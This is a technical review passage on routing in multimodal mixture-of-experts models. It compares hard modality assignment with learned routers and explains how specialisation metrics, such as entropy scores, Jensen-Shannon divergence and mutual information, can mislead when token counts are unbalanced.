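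Deng and colleagues compared three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained with the same data and amount of computation. The first was an ordinary transformer, the second had a separate feed-forward network for VAE tokens, and the third had a complete second transformer for them. The third did best, most clearly at generating images. They conclude that training for understanding and training for generation may move the weights in different directions. This supports separating the two functions, but no version divided text from all images, so the experiment doesn't show that dividing by function is better than dividing by modality.

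Other models divide their experts differently. MINT, the model in *Towards Enhanced Image Generation Via Multi-modal Chain of Thought* (2025), has one expert for language, one for the meaning of images and one for generating them, each with its own attention matrices, feed-forward networks and normalisations. *TwinVLA* (2025) draws on MoT to coordinate two single-arm models in a two-armed robot, and both models process the same kinds of data.

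### Who supplies the label?

In all of these models, the label comes from the software that prepares the input. MoMa's image codes are a fixed part of its vocabulary, so a token's number identifies its modality. In BAGEL, the label depends on which encoder produced the token. Liang and colleagues' algorithm for MoT takes each token's modality as an input. These labels are reliable because they record how a token entered the network, but they don't describe its content.

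In MoMa and MoT, every patch of a photographed page counts as an image token, so the image experts have to learn to process printed words even though the text experts already process the same words in typed form. The two groups can't share feed-forward weights, and information can pass between them only through attention. BAGEL instead sends patches of the page and typed words to the same expert.

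A learned router could in principle recognise the words and send the patches to text experts. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) examined a related case by giving models with learned routing ASCII art, which is pictures made of typed characters. When the researchers rendered the art as an image, its tokens went mostly to the same experts as a photograph's. When they entered it as text, its tokens went to these vision experts far more often than those of ordinary captions did, though only at about the rate expected from an even spread. Shuffling the characters made the picture unrecognisable but didn't change the routing. These routers evidently responded to the form of the input rather than to what it depicted, so learned routing doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.

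An image expert in MoMa is one that processes image tokens, which is not quite the same as one that produces images. MoMa uses the same codes for images it reads and images it generates, so both go to the same experts. But the model predicts each token from the vector of the token before it. If a caption directly follows a picture, its first word is predicted from the vector of the last image code, which image experts helped to produce. Likewise, text experts help to determine the first code of a picture that follows text. Putting a special marker between the two would only move the problem, because the marker also has to be labelled as image or text.

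### When the division is wrong

Speech could plausibly be grouped with text, because it consists of words, or kept separate, because it is sound. The tokeniser used for MoT turns every 40 milliseconds of speech into one of 500 possible tokens. A spoken "dog" lasting 0.4 seconds becomes ten tokens, while the typed word may be only one.

Liang and colleagues measured what happens when two modalities share a transformer and the third keeps its own. They compared these versions with the full three-way separation:

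| Modalities that share a transformer | Images | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and speech | Most of the gain kept | Worse | Worse |
| Images and speech | Gain largely kept | Gain kept | Worse |
| Text and images | Gain lost | Gain lost | Gain kept |

Grouping speech with text hurt both, even though they can express the same words. When images and speech shared weights, performance dropped little on images but a lot on speech. One likely reason is that training drew on the text-and-image data six times as often as the speech data, so images had much more influence on the shared weights. The losses reflect a smaller model as well as conflict between modalities, because merging two transformers into one reduces the total number of weights, although the computation per token stays the same.

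*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) also finds that text and images interfere with each other, this time in mixture-of-experts models, but that audio interferes with almost neither. This suggests that text and images would benefit most from separation. It seems at odds with the decline in text performance when text shared a transformer with speech, although the two studies use different architectures. Training can't correct a bad division made by a hard rule. If tokens from different groups would benefit from sharing an expert, the router can't send them to the same one, and if tokens within a group conflict, it can separate them only when that group has several experts.

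Assigning experts becomes harder as modalities are added, because it is often unclear what should count as a separate modality. *Dynin-Omni* (2026) treats a video as a sequence of images and encodes each frame with its ordinary image tokeniser. A rule based on token codes would then send video to the image experts, though video could have its own experts if it had a separate tokeniser. An engineer who adds X-rays or depth maps must also decide whether to treat them as images.

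Lin and colleagues note that their formula extends to any number of modalities, but the number of weights grows with each one. At BEiT-3's size, thirty modalities with an expert each in every layer would need about 21 billion parameters for the experts alone. Thirty copies of a 7-billion-parameter transformer, as in MoT, would need about 210 billion. The computation per token would hardly change, but the weights would take up memory, and the experts for rare modalities would have little training data. A model with learned routing can instead keep a fixed pool of experts and route new kinds of token to it. Zheng and colleagues report that ERNIE 5.0 does this for text, images, video and audio.

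## What separation means and how it is measured

Researchers who call experts "separated", "specialised" or "interpretable" may be relying on very different kinds of evidence. Counting the tokens that reach an expert and removing the expert are different tests, and neither shows what the expert does with its input. A comparison of learned routing and hard assignment therefore depends on which property researchers mean and how they measure it.

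### Four properties that can come apart

Experts can be separated by modality in two senses. Routing separation means that image and text tokens go to different experts. Functional separation means that changing or removing an expert affects how the model processes one modality but not the other.

Two further properties make experts easier to inspect. An assignment is predictable if an investigator knows in advance which experts can process a token, and those experts stay the same across datasets. An expert is describable if someone can state what kind of input it handles or what it does with that input.

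Each property can hold without the other three. Suppose training has left an early-fusion model with all image patches in experts 1 and 2 and all words in experts 3 and 4. Its routing separation is perfect on the test data, but nobody could have predicted which experts would take the images, and X-rays might be routed differently. The patches that reach expert 1 have nothing recognisable in common. Editing expert 1 also changes the text the model writes, because words draw on patches through attention.

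A rule could send every token in an odd position to expert 1 and every token in an even position to expert 2. The assignment would be completely predictable, but both experts would process both modalities, neither would have a describable speciality, and removing either one would harm performance on both images and text.

A learned router might instead send everything to do with animals to one expert and everything to do with vehicles to another. These experts are easy to describe, but they are not separated by modality in either sense, because the patch showing the dog's ear and the word "dog" go to the same expert. Another training run might have divided the work differently.

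Functional separation can also exist alone. Suppose a model keeps images and captions apart in attention, as LIMoE does. Its router sends equal proportions of patches and words to expert 1, but the expert's output for words is close to zero. Removing the expert harms image processing and leaves caption processing intact, even though the token counts show no separation. The router learned this arrangement, so it wasn't predictable, and the patches that depend on expert 1 may follow no identifiable pattern.

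*Modular Deep Learning* (2023), a survey of networks built from separate modules, points out that when a model learns its routing, what each module specialises in is unknown. *Lit Up but Not Needed* compares routing counts to brain scans, which show where activity occurs but not whether the brain needs that activity for the task.

### Token shares and the specialisation score

To measure routing separation, researchers run a model on images and text and count the tokens that each expert receives. Let expert $e$ receive $n_e^{I}$ image tokens and $n_e^{T}$ text tokens. Its raw text share is

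$$r_e = \frac{n_e^{T}}{n_e^{I} + n_e^{T}}$$

Shukor and colleagues summarise a layer with a specialisation score, which is one minus the binary entropy of each expert's token shares, averaged over the layer's $E$ experts:

$$S = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(1 - H_2(r_e)\big), \qquad H_2(r) = -r\log_2 r - (1-r)\log_2(1-r)$$

An expert that receives equal numbers of image and text tokens scores 0, and an expert that receives only one modality scores 1. The score rises slowly at first. An expert with a 75/25 split scores 0.19, one with a 90/10 split scores 0.53, and one with a 99/1 split scores 0.92, so a score near 0.5 reflects a strong preference.

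The average does not show how much the experts differ from one another. A layer scores 0.5 if every expert takes about 89 per cent of its tokens from one modality, but also if half its experts take all their tokens from one modality and the other half take equal numbers from both.

Counts also don't measure how much each expert contributes. Qwen3-VL sends every token to eight experts in each layer, and an expert that supplies 2 per cent of the combined output counts as much as one that supplies 50 per cent.

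### The base-rate trap

Suppose a batch contains 2,700 image tokens and 100 text tokens, the same 27-to-one ratio as in the largest LIMoE model. A router that ignores modality spreads both kinds evenly over four experts, so each expert receives 675 image tokens and 25 text tokens. Every expert's raw text share is then 3.6 per cent, and the layer's specialisation score is about 0.78. The score is high only because the batch contains so little text, even though none of the experts has specialised.

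The remedy is to divide each modality's counts by that modality's total. This gives the share of all image tokens that go to expert $e$, written $P(e \mid I)$, and the corresponding share of text tokens, $P(e \mid T)$. *Lit Up but Not Needed* uses these to define a balanced text share:

$$b_e = \frac{P(e \mid T)}{P(e \mid I) + P(e \mid T)}$$

In the example, every expert receives a quarter of the image tokens and a quarter of the text tokens. Each balanced share is therefore one half, and the specialisation score falls to zero.

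Raw counts can even rank routers in the wrong order. Suppose a second router sends 70 per cent of image tokens to expert 1 and 10 per cent to each of the others, but sends 10 per cent of text tokens to expert 1 and 30 per cent to each of the others. With the same batch, expert 1 receives 1,890 image tokens and 10 text tokens, and each of the others receives 270 and 30. The second router's raw specialisation score is 0.64, lower than that of the first router, which ignores modality. With balanced shares, the second router scores 0.26 and the first scores zero.

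The trap arises in the data that *Lit Up but Not Needed* used for Qwen3-VL, where image tokens outnumbered text tokens 18 to one and 60 per cent of all experts had a raw text share below 5 per cent. If routing had not depended on modality, every expert would have had a raw text share of 5.3 per cent. An expert at the 5 per cent threshold has a balanced text share of about 49 per cent, so it has almost no preference for either modality.

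Researchers can also avoid the problem by sampling equal numbers of image and text tokens. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* drew 3,840 image patches and 3,840 text tokens, so its raw shares were already balanced.

A balanced share does not measure how many tokens an expert receives. In Qwen3-VL, 983 experts have a balanced text share of at most 5 per cent. Only 727 meet the definition of "vision-exclusive" in *Lit Up but Not Needed*, which sets a looser limit on text but requires the expert to receive more than an equal share of image tokens. At least 256 of the 983 therefore look highly specialised but receive no more than an equal share of image tokens.

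### How the Apple study normalises its counts

In their scaling-law study, Shukor and colleagues don't make clear which version of the score they used. They call the plotted token counts "normalized" but don't say whether they divided each modality's counts by its own total before calculating the entropy.

Normalisation would hardly matter for their training mixture. It contains 1.19 image tokens per text token, so a router that ignored modality would get a raw score of only about 0.005. However, they report the score separately for two datasets, one of which consists of captioned images with 256 tokens per image. If captions averaged 25 tokens, an invented but plausible figure, the same router would score 0.57 without normalisation.

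Changes in their score between layers are more reliable evidence than its absolute level. All layers process the same tokens, so the ratio of image to text tokens can't by itself make one layer score higher than another. The reversed ranking in the earlier example also required very uneven loads, with expert 1 taking 68 per cent of all tokens. When loads are equal, a raw score always rises with separation, and these models were trained with a load-balancing loss.

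An appendix to the same study defines the specialisation score differently, as the average absolute difference between the share of tokens assigned to each expert and an even share of $1/E$. This measures how unevenly a modality uses the experts, which isn't the same as separation. If images and text both send 70 per cent of their tokens to expert 1 and 10 per cent to each of three others, the score is 0.225 for both modalities, although their routing is identical. The main text's entropy-based definition measures separation better, provided that the counts are balanced.

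### Jensen-Shannon divergence and distance

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the two modalities' distributions over experts directly. Write $P(e)$ for the share of image tokens that go to expert $e$, $Q(e)$ for the share of text tokens, and $A(e)$ for the average of the two. Then

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_e P(e)\log_2\frac{P(e)}{A(e)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_e Q(e)\log_2\frac{Q(e)}{A(e)}$$

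The divergence is zero if images and text use every expert in the same proportions, and one if they share no experts. Each distribution sums to one regardless of its token count, so having more tokens from one modality doesn't by itself change the divergence.

For the second router above, $P = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ and $Q = (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3)$, which gives $A = (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$. The first sum is 0.27 and the second is 0.33, so the divergence is about 0.30.

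Some papers report the square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is about 0.54 here. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) prefers it because it is a true metric, so the distance between two points is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. This helps when comparing three or more kinds of token. Suppose images all go to expert 1, text all goes to expert 2, and audio is split evenly between them. The divergence from audio is 0.31 for both images and text, but the divergence between images and text is 1, which is greater than the sum of the other two, 0.62. The corresponding distances are 0.56, 0.56 and 1, and here the first two add up to 1.12, which is greater than 1.

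Readers also have to check the base of the logarithm and any further scaling. With natural logarithms instead of base two, the divergence in the main example would be 0.21 instead of 0.30. *RA-MoE* (2026), which compares how a model routes different languages, divides the divergence by the gap between the highest possible entropy and the average entropy of the two distributions. This scaling would change the example's base-two value from 0.30 to 0.79.

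This scaling accounts for the fact that two distributions can't differ much if both spread over nearly all the experts. It can also make trivial differences look large. Suppose images use four experts in the proportions 27, 23, 27 and 23 per cent, and text uses them in the proportions 23, 27, 23 and 27 per cent. The ordinary divergence is only 0.005, but the scaled version reaches its maximum of 1.

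Measured separation also depends on which tokens are counted. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* counts expert assignments over a separate validation set for each modality, and its vision set also contains text. If 10 per cent of the tokens in such a set were text and the count included them, even a model with perfect routing separation would score 0.76 instead of 1. An effect of that size couldn't explain the near-zero divergences the paper reports, but it could distort a comparison between two well-separated models.

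The same formula can assess a single expert. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), a study of language models, compares the mix of tokens that an expert receives with the mix in its whole layer. The two can differ by chance if the expert receives few tokens, so the study subtracts the average score that an expert would get from the same number of tokens drawn at random.

The correction would matter for specialisation scores too. An expert with no preference that receives four tokens from a balanced sample scores 0.22 on average. With 1,000 tokens, this average falls below 0.001.

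When one modality dominates, comparing an expert with its layer can give very different scores to two experts that each process only one modality. At 27 image tokens per text token, a text-only expert scores 0.89 because it differs sharply from the layer. An image-only expert scores 0.02 because almost every token in the layer is an image token.

### Mutual information between expert and modality

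Mutual information, which LIMoE's entropy losses apply to tokens and experts within one modality, can also measure how much an expert's identity reveals about a token's modality. If $p(e,m)$ is the share of all tokens that belong to modality $m$ and go to expert $e$, then

$$I(E;M) = \sum_{e,m} p(e,m)\log_2\frac{p(e,m)}{p(e)\,p(m)}$$

The measure is zero if image tokens make up the same proportion of the tokens sent to every expert. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) uses the same measure to test whether a network sends different classes of input to different modules.

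When the two modalities have equal weight, this quantity equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It then also equals the specialisation score calculated from balanced shares, provided the average gives busier experts more weight. The second router's specialisation score is 0.26 rather than 0.30 only because the ordinary score weights all experts equally.

With unequal numbers of tokens, mutual information has a lower ceiling. At a ratio of 27 to one, anyone who guesses "image" will nearly always be right, so there is little left for the expert's identity to reveal. Even perfect separation yields only 0.22 bits. The table applies all four measures to the same batch of 2,700 image tokens and 100 text tokens:

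| Router | Raw specialisation score | Balanced specialisation score | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores modality | 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly separates the modalities | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Separates them completely | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.22 |

The balanced specialisation score and the divergence are the easiest to compare across datasets. Mutual information is useful for measuring how much we can learn about the tokens in a particular batch from which experts they went to.

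### Measuring the other three properties

The Jensen-Shannon divergence can also test whether an assignment is stable, by comparing how the model routes image tokens from two datasets, such as holiday photographs and X-rays, rather than images and text. A low value means that the model routes both datasets similarly. A high value doesn't necessarily mean that the division between modalities has broken down, because the X-rays may have gone to other experts that also process only images. Calculating the divergence both for individual experts and for the image and text experts as groups can help distinguish these cases.

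Descriptions are harder to score. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* introduces a method called ExpertLens, which uses the row $w_e$ of the router matrix that scores expert $e$. The method multiplies this row by the matrix $U$ that the model normally uses to turn its final vectors into scores for words. It then takes the ten highest-scoring vocabulary tokens and calculates the fraction that relate to a domain $d$:

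$$z_e = U w_e, \qquad S_e(d) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{v \in \text{Top-}10(z_e)} \text{Rel}(v, d)$$

$\text{Rel}(v,d)$ is 1 if a language model judges token $v$ to be related to domain $d$, and 0 otherwise. For example, an expert counts as medical if at least nine of its ten tokens are medical. The researchers checked these labels against actual routing in one layer of Qwen3-VL. Medical, mathematical and remote-sensing data mostly activated the experts with matching labels, although the match was weaker for mathematical text.

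The labels can thus predict which inputs an expert will receive, but not what the expert does with them, because the method uses the router's weights, not the expert's. An expert labelled "medical" could be identifying diseases or merely adjusting the contrast between light and dark patches.

Measuring functional separation requires an intervention. If $L_m$ is the model's average error on modality $m$, the effect of removing expert $e$ is

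$$\Delta_m(e) = L_m(\text{without } e) - L_m(\text{intact})$$

For a functionally separate image expert, $\Delta$ is large for images and close to zero for text. If $\Delta$ is close to zero for both, the model can do without the expert, which is a different result from separation. The value for text also depends on whether the text test includes images, since image experts may affect text that follows a photograph through attention. *Lit Up but Not Needed* and other studies, covered later, report such interventions.

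### Why hard assignment scores perfectly

Under hard assignment, the routing measures (the specialisation score and the Jensen-Shannon divergence) always equal one, because no text token can enter an image expert. They equal one even before training, when the weights are random. They would also equal one if both expert groups had identical weights, so that either group would process a token in the same way. A score of one therefore confirms that the program follows its routing rule, but it is no evidence that the experts have learned different things.

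Hard assignment gives a perfect score only for the division that its rule makes. In VLMo's upper layers, image and text tokens from the same pair share one expert, so the divergence between modalities is zero. If BAGEL sent half of its image tokens to its generation expert and the other half, along with all the text, to its understanding expert, the divergence between images and text would be 0.31. Like the perfect score, these values follow from the design and can be calculated without running the model.

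*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) includes a modular system that it describes as having "perfect specialization" because its routing follows the known structure of the task. The paper compares systems that learn their own routing against this one, and examines whether perfect specialisation improves performance. It thus treats specialisation and its usefulness as separate questions, a distinction that a high score can easily obscure.

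A learned router's score is a finding because it could have been different. Published divergences between images and text range from almost zero to about half a bit, as the next section shows. To attribute a high value to training, researchers would need to compare it with an untrained router's, because image and text vectors can differ from the start, and even a random matrix may then send them to different experts.

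Training losses can also weaken the evidence. *Soft Modality-Guided Expert Specialization in MoE-VLMs* (Bo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss that uses the mutual information between modalities and groups of experts to encourage specialisation. High mutual information after training then shows that the loss worked, but not that the model would have separated the modalities without it. The survey *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026) describes such designs by how strongly a token's modality should constrain the experts' specialisation. A stronger constraint makes a high score weaker evidence of what the model learned.

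Someone who has to certify that image experts never process text needs a guarantee, and hard assignment provides one for every possible input. Measurements of a learned router cover only the inputs that were tested. If an expert received no text in a random sample of 10,000 text tokens, the true share of text tokens routed to it could still be as high as 0.03 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, it would receive about 300 of the next million text tokens, and it could receive more if the new data differed from the sample.

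The objection is right about predictability, where hard assignment is clearly better. But the guarantee comes from the routing rule, which the inspector can read in the code, and the perfect score adds nothing to it. The guarantee also covers only which weights process a token. If an engineer retrains only the image experts of a model such as MoMa, the output probabilities for text-only prompts will stay exactly the same, because those prompts never reach the changed weights. If a prompt includes a photograph, the model's answer can change, because the text tokens attend to image tokens that the retrained experts have processed.

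## How far learned routers separate images from text

Some learned routers send images and text to largely different experts, while others send both to mostly the same ones. Separation is clear in Apple's early-fusion models and in the largest LIMoE model. In Qwen3-VL, hundreds of experts process images almost exclusively, but experts that favour text still process many image patches. The models in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* show almost no separation, and nobody has established why.

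### LIMoE: a few text experts and many mixed ones

Mustafa and colleagues counted tokens in two small LIMoE models with eight experts per layer and in their largest model, which has 32. On training data, most experts in the small models processed both images and text. In the largest model, only three or four experts per layer handled text.

The entropy thresholds are a simpler explanation for this than the idea that routers separate the modalities better when they have more experts to choose from. One of the small models had a soft minimum of six experts for text and six for images, but only eight experts in the layer. If the router meets both thresholds, at least four experts must process both modalities, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed 0.42.

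In the other small model, the soft minimum was three experts for text and 25 for images, which a layer of eight experts cannot reach. The loss therefore kept pushing images towards an even spread over all eight experts, including those that took text. Neither model shows what the router would have done without this pressure.

The largest model had soft minimums of four experts for text and 25 for images. These add up to 29 of its 32 experts, so the thresholds allowed complete separation. However, the earlier estimate, which assumes equal loads, implies that nearly three-quarters of the tokens its text experts process are image patches. On the same assumption, the text experts would take only 9 per cent of all patches, so the divergence between images and text would be about 0.77. An expert can therefore receive a quarter of all text and still process mostly images, because the data contain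 far more patches than text tokens.

Two other models with 32 experts show the same asymmetry. Text needed only about its soft minimum of experts, four in one model and nine in the other, while images needed nearly all 32.

The text counts also include padding, the filler tokens that bring every caption up to 16 tokens. Several layers of the largest model have an expert that processes mostly padding, so a count of three or four text experts may include one that does little with language. One expert in layer 14 processed nouns and adjectives but no verbs, prepositions or determiners, while some experts in other layers processed a mix of token types.

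### Apple's model: separation at both ends

Shukor and colleagues examined a 24-layer early-fusion model with 1 billion active parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. Each layer sends each token to one of eight experts. They calculated the specialisation score on captioned images and on web documents that combine text and images. On both, the score is high in the early layers, falls towards the middle and rises again at the end. The first layer has the most experts that take only one modality, and several experts in the model are shared between modalities.

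Shukor and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent higher-level features common to images and text, which would make shared experts useful there. Routers may separate the two in early layers mainly because image patches and words enter the network differently. A patch has passed through only one linear layer and one attention step before it reaches the first router, so its vector may still reflect that difference.

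The rise at the end is harder to interpret because this model generates only text. In the last layer, the output for a patch can affect the training error only if the next token is a word. For all other patches, the choice of expert doesn't affect this error, but the load-balancing loss still applies. If text tokens fill some of the experts, this loss pushes patches towards the rest. The last layer could then separate the modalities without any of its experts having learned to process images. This explanation doesn't apply to earlier layers, because later words can still use those layers' patch outputs through attention.

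### Qwen3-VL: image experts without equally pure text experts

*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* measured three released models on a balanced sample of image patches and text tokens from seven datasets of general, medical, mathematical and scientific questions about images. For each expert, the researchers calculated the share of activations that came from text.

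Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each, or 6,144 experts. The share of an expert's activations that come from text has a distribution with two peaks, with 462 experts between 0 and 5 per cent and 433 between 60 and 65 per cent. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak. If the routers ignored modality, the text shares would cluster around 50 per cent. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the two peaks, because each expert received 480 activations on average. If these were independent, chance would typically move an unspecialised expert's text share only about two percentage points from 50.

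The two figures count only the experts in the two tallest bars of a histogram, which together hold 15 per cent of all experts. They are not the total numbers of image experts and text experts. The two bars also represent very different degrees of separation. An expert with a text share of 2.5 per cent has a specialisation score of 0.83, while one with a text share of 62.5 per cent scores only 0.05 because it still receives three image patches for every five text tokens.

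The paper concludes that most experts strongly favour one modality. This fairly describes the experts at the lower peak, but the paper also reports that text-specialised experts have text shares spread between 60 and 80 per cent. An expert that takes a fifth or more of its input from images is mixed by most standards. In this model, experts that rarely process text are much easier to find than experts that rarely process images.

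Gemma 4 26B-A4B also has two peaks, while Kimi-VL-A3B is closer to having one. The researchers think Kimi-VL's smaller number of experts is the likely reason. This can't be a general rule, because Apple's model has only eight experts per layer and still separates the modalities clearly.

### How routing changes with the data

An expert's share of text depends on the data as well as the model. Mustafa and colleagues measured the small LIMoE models on training data, then ran them without further training on ImageNet and on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The experts' loads became uneven, and the experts dropped many tokens, mostly image patches. On COCO, two layers of one model each had one expert that processed only text.

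The router may not have reserved these experts for text. LIMoE usually ranks text above image patches when an expert is full, so an expert could receive both and then drop the patches. Counts of processed tokens would then make it look like a text expert, even though the router had also sent it patches. This discrepancy can't arise in models that drop no tokens, such as Apple's.

Results for Qwen3-VL also vary between studies. *Lit Up but Not Needed* found 983 experts with a balanced text share of at most 5 per cent, more than twice the 462 found here. Different datasets may explain the gap, but the studies may also have used different model versions or counted activations differently.

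Different images can go to different experts even when the division between images and text stays the same. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* compared the experts activated by patches from 200 object classes, across all 19,900 pairs of classes. Classes with related meanings shared more experts, but distance in meaning accounted for only about 14 per cent of the variation in overlap (a correlation of −0.38). Some pairs that look quite different, such as jellyfish and sea slugs, still activated similar sets of experts.

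ElKady and colleagues tested how the routing of audio, video and text in Qwen3-Omni varies across 13 video topics. For each modality, they compared the sets of activated experts using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.97 over the first 28 layers and 0.88 over all 48. The last 20 layers must therefore average about 0.75. At that similarity, two sets of equal size would share about six of every seven experts.

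ElKady and colleagues conclude that the early layers route mainly by modality and the later ones increasingly by content. The similarities support the claim about later layers better than the claim about early ones. They were calculated within each modality, so they would also be close to one if audio, video and text all used the same experts regardless of topic. Showing that early routing depends on modality would require comparing the modalities with one another.

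They also report that, of the 20 experts most active in the first 28 layers, 18 reappear in the last 20 layers for audio, 16 for video and 11 for text. They interpret this as a sign of stable pathways for audio and video. But experts with the same number in different layers are unrelated, so it is unclear what this overlap measures.

Routing entropy, a separate measurement of how widely the routing is spread across experts, peaked at 3.97 nats in layer 5 and fell to 3.12 by layer 47. These values are equivalent to an even spread over 53 and 23 experts. Routing therefore becomes more concentrated with depth, but entropy doesn't show whether the modalities concentrate on the same experts.

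### A model family with almost no separation

*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* presents the clearest contrary evidence. Its main models have between 457 million and 8.3 billion parameters. Each of their 32 layers has one shared expert and 16 routed experts, and each token uses two of the routed experts. The researchers counted the assignments of tokens to experts on validation sets of 100 million tokens per modality.

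In the largest of these models, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, averaged over layers, was 0.003 between text and images and 0.003 to 0.004 between text and audio. Divergences were at most 0.01 in every model except the smallest, where they were below 0.03. At 0.003, knowing which expert a token went to gives almost no information about its modality. For example, this value would arise if half of the 16 experts each took 6.7 per cent of the image assignments and 5.8 per cent of the text assignments, and the other half did the reverse.

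The captions in the vision validation set can't account for this result. A model with perfect separation would score 0.003 only if more than 99 per cent of that set were text.

The researchers examined routing because they wanted to explain another finding. They had fitted a formula for how many of a model's $N$ parameters are effectively available to modality $m$ when it makes up a share $h_m$ of the training tokens:

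$$N_{\text{eff}}^{(m)} = N\, e^{c_m(1-h_m)}$$

The fitted values of $c_m$ were −0.46 for text, −0.85 for images and −1.87 for audio. If half of the training tokens come from other modalities, the effective size of the model falls to 79 per cent for text, 65 per cent for images and 39 per cent for audio.

The routing counts show that each modality uses all experts in nearly equal proportions, so the loss can't be explained by each modality having only some of the experts to itself. The researchers conclude that capacity is lost because the modalities share experts and compete for the same weights.

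Another set of runs in the same paper suggests the opposite. The researchers kept the text at 100 billion tokens and divided another 50 billion between images and audio in five proportions. The loss on text stayed flat, while the losses on images and audio changed smoothly with the amount of data for each. The paper interprets this pattern as a sign that routing isolates the modalities, but the routing counts are much more direct evidence. Text made up two-thirds of the tokens in all five cases, so its loss could stay flat even if it shared every expert with images and audio.

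These models separate images from text only slightly, mainly in the layers nearest the output, and the separation shrinks as the models grow. Unlike Apple's model, they predict image codes as well as words, so their last layers have to prepare vectors for two kinds of output, which encourages specialisation among the experts there. They don't show the strong separation found in the early layers of Apple's model.

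### What load balancing permits

The researchers suspect that the load-balancing loss partly causes the diffuse routing. It can't be the whole explanation, because Shukor and colleagues also used such a loss, with a weight of 0.01, and their experts still separated images from text. It also matters which tokens the software balances together.

Suppose a layer routes each token to one of four experts, and half of all training tokens come from images. One router spreads tokens evenly across all four experts regardless of modality. Another splits image tokens evenly between experts 1 and 2, and text tokens evenly between experts 3 and 4. Both routers give the chosen expert a probability of 1 for every token, so each expert's average probability equals its share of the tokens.

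If the loss is calculated over a batch that is half images and half text, each expert receives a quarter of the tokens under either router. Both routers get the lowest possible penalty, $\alpha$, so the loss favors neither separating nor mixing the modalities.

Now suppose that each batch contains only images or only text. In an image batch, the second router sends half of the tokens to expert 1 and half to expert 2, so the penalty is $\alpha \cdot 4 \cdot (0.5^2 + 0.5^2) = 2\alpha$. The penalty is the same for text batches. The router that ignores modality still has a penalty of $\alpha$, so the penalty now discourages separation in every batch, even though the second router's loads would be balanced over the whole dataset.

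Intermediate cases follow the same pattern. If images make up a share $h$ of the tokens in the batch, the penalty for the second router is $\alpha\,[1 + 4(h - \tfrac{1}{2})^2]$:

| Share of images in the batch | Router that ignores modality | Two image and two text experts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |
| 75% | $\alpha$ | $1.25\alpha$ |
| 90% | $\alpha$ | $1.64\alpha$ |
| 100% | $\alpha$ | $2\alpha$ |

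If every batch were 75 per cent images, the router could still get the minimum penalty by using three experts for images and one for text. But a fixed division of experts can suit only one proportion, so the average penalty rises when the proportion varies from batch to batch. When the average image share is one half, the average penalty for the two-and-two split is $\alpha\,[1 + 4\,\text{Var}(h)]$, where $\text{Var}(h)$ is the variance of the image share between batches.

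"Batch" here means the set of tokens over which the software calculates the loss. This set may be smaller than the full training batch, because the software can calculate the loss separately for each chip or even each sequence and then average the results. A training batch that mixes images and text can therefore still contain many sets that are mostly images or mostly text.

LIMoE's classic losses cover images and text together, so they permit separation. Mustafa and colleagues also tested routing tokens in smaller groups and calculating the losses within each group. Zero-shot accuracy was 56.7 per cent with all 27,136 tokens on a device in one group, 56.1 per cent with four groups, 47.4 per cent with eight and 0.1 per cent with 128. They suggest that smaller groups may make the statistics noisier or may contain very similar tokens, which are harder to spread over the experts. Because they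 measured accuracy rather than separation, the results support the thought experiment only indirectly, but they do show that the choice of group can determine whether training works at all.

Shukor and colleagues don't state which tokens they calculate the load-balancing loss over. Their batches hold about 2,000 sequences, and nine in ten samples come from captioned images or documents that mix images and text. If they calculated the loss over whole batches, the proportion of images would hardly vary from one batch to the next, and the loss would not stop the router from separating the modalities.

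With 54 per cent of the tokens coming from images, perfect balance over eight experts would require 4.35 image experts, so at least one expert would have to handle both image and text tokens. This would limit the raw specialisation score to about 0.88. A layer with 128 experts could score much closer to one.

The diffuse routing in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* seems to result from balancing the load within each modality. A mixed-batch loss requires only that the combined load be even, so images could favour some experts as long as text favoured the others. Balancing each modality separately pushes both towards an even spread over all experts, which is the pattern the paper reports.

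The resemblance suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models were trained this way. A router that failed to learn useful distinctions could also spread every modality evenly. The models' text, vision and audio data come from separate collections, so much depends on whether the training software mixed them within each group of tokens. A larger weight on the loss would matter only if the groups were unevenly mixed, because on evenly mixed groups the penalty is the same whether or not the router separates the modalities.

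### Other differences between the models

The models also differ in ways that have nothing to do with load balancing:

| Model | Experts per layer | Image input | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest LIMoE model | 32, one per token | Patches | Token counts, training data | Text goes to 3 or 4 experts |
| Apple's early-fusion model | 8, one per token | Patches | Specialisation score, captioned images and web documents | High in early and last layers |
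| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 128, eight per token | Output of a vision encoder | Text share of activations, seven question datasets | Peaks at 0–5% and 60–65% |
| Largest main model in the data-mixture study | 16, two per token, plus one shared | Discrete codes | Jensen-Shannon divergence, validation sets | 0.003 |

Training from scratch can't explain why some routers separate images from text and others don't. LIMoE, Apple's model and the data-mixture models all started from random weights, but only the data-mixture models failed to separate the two. Qwen3-VL and Aria were both built on language models, and both have experts that mainly process images.

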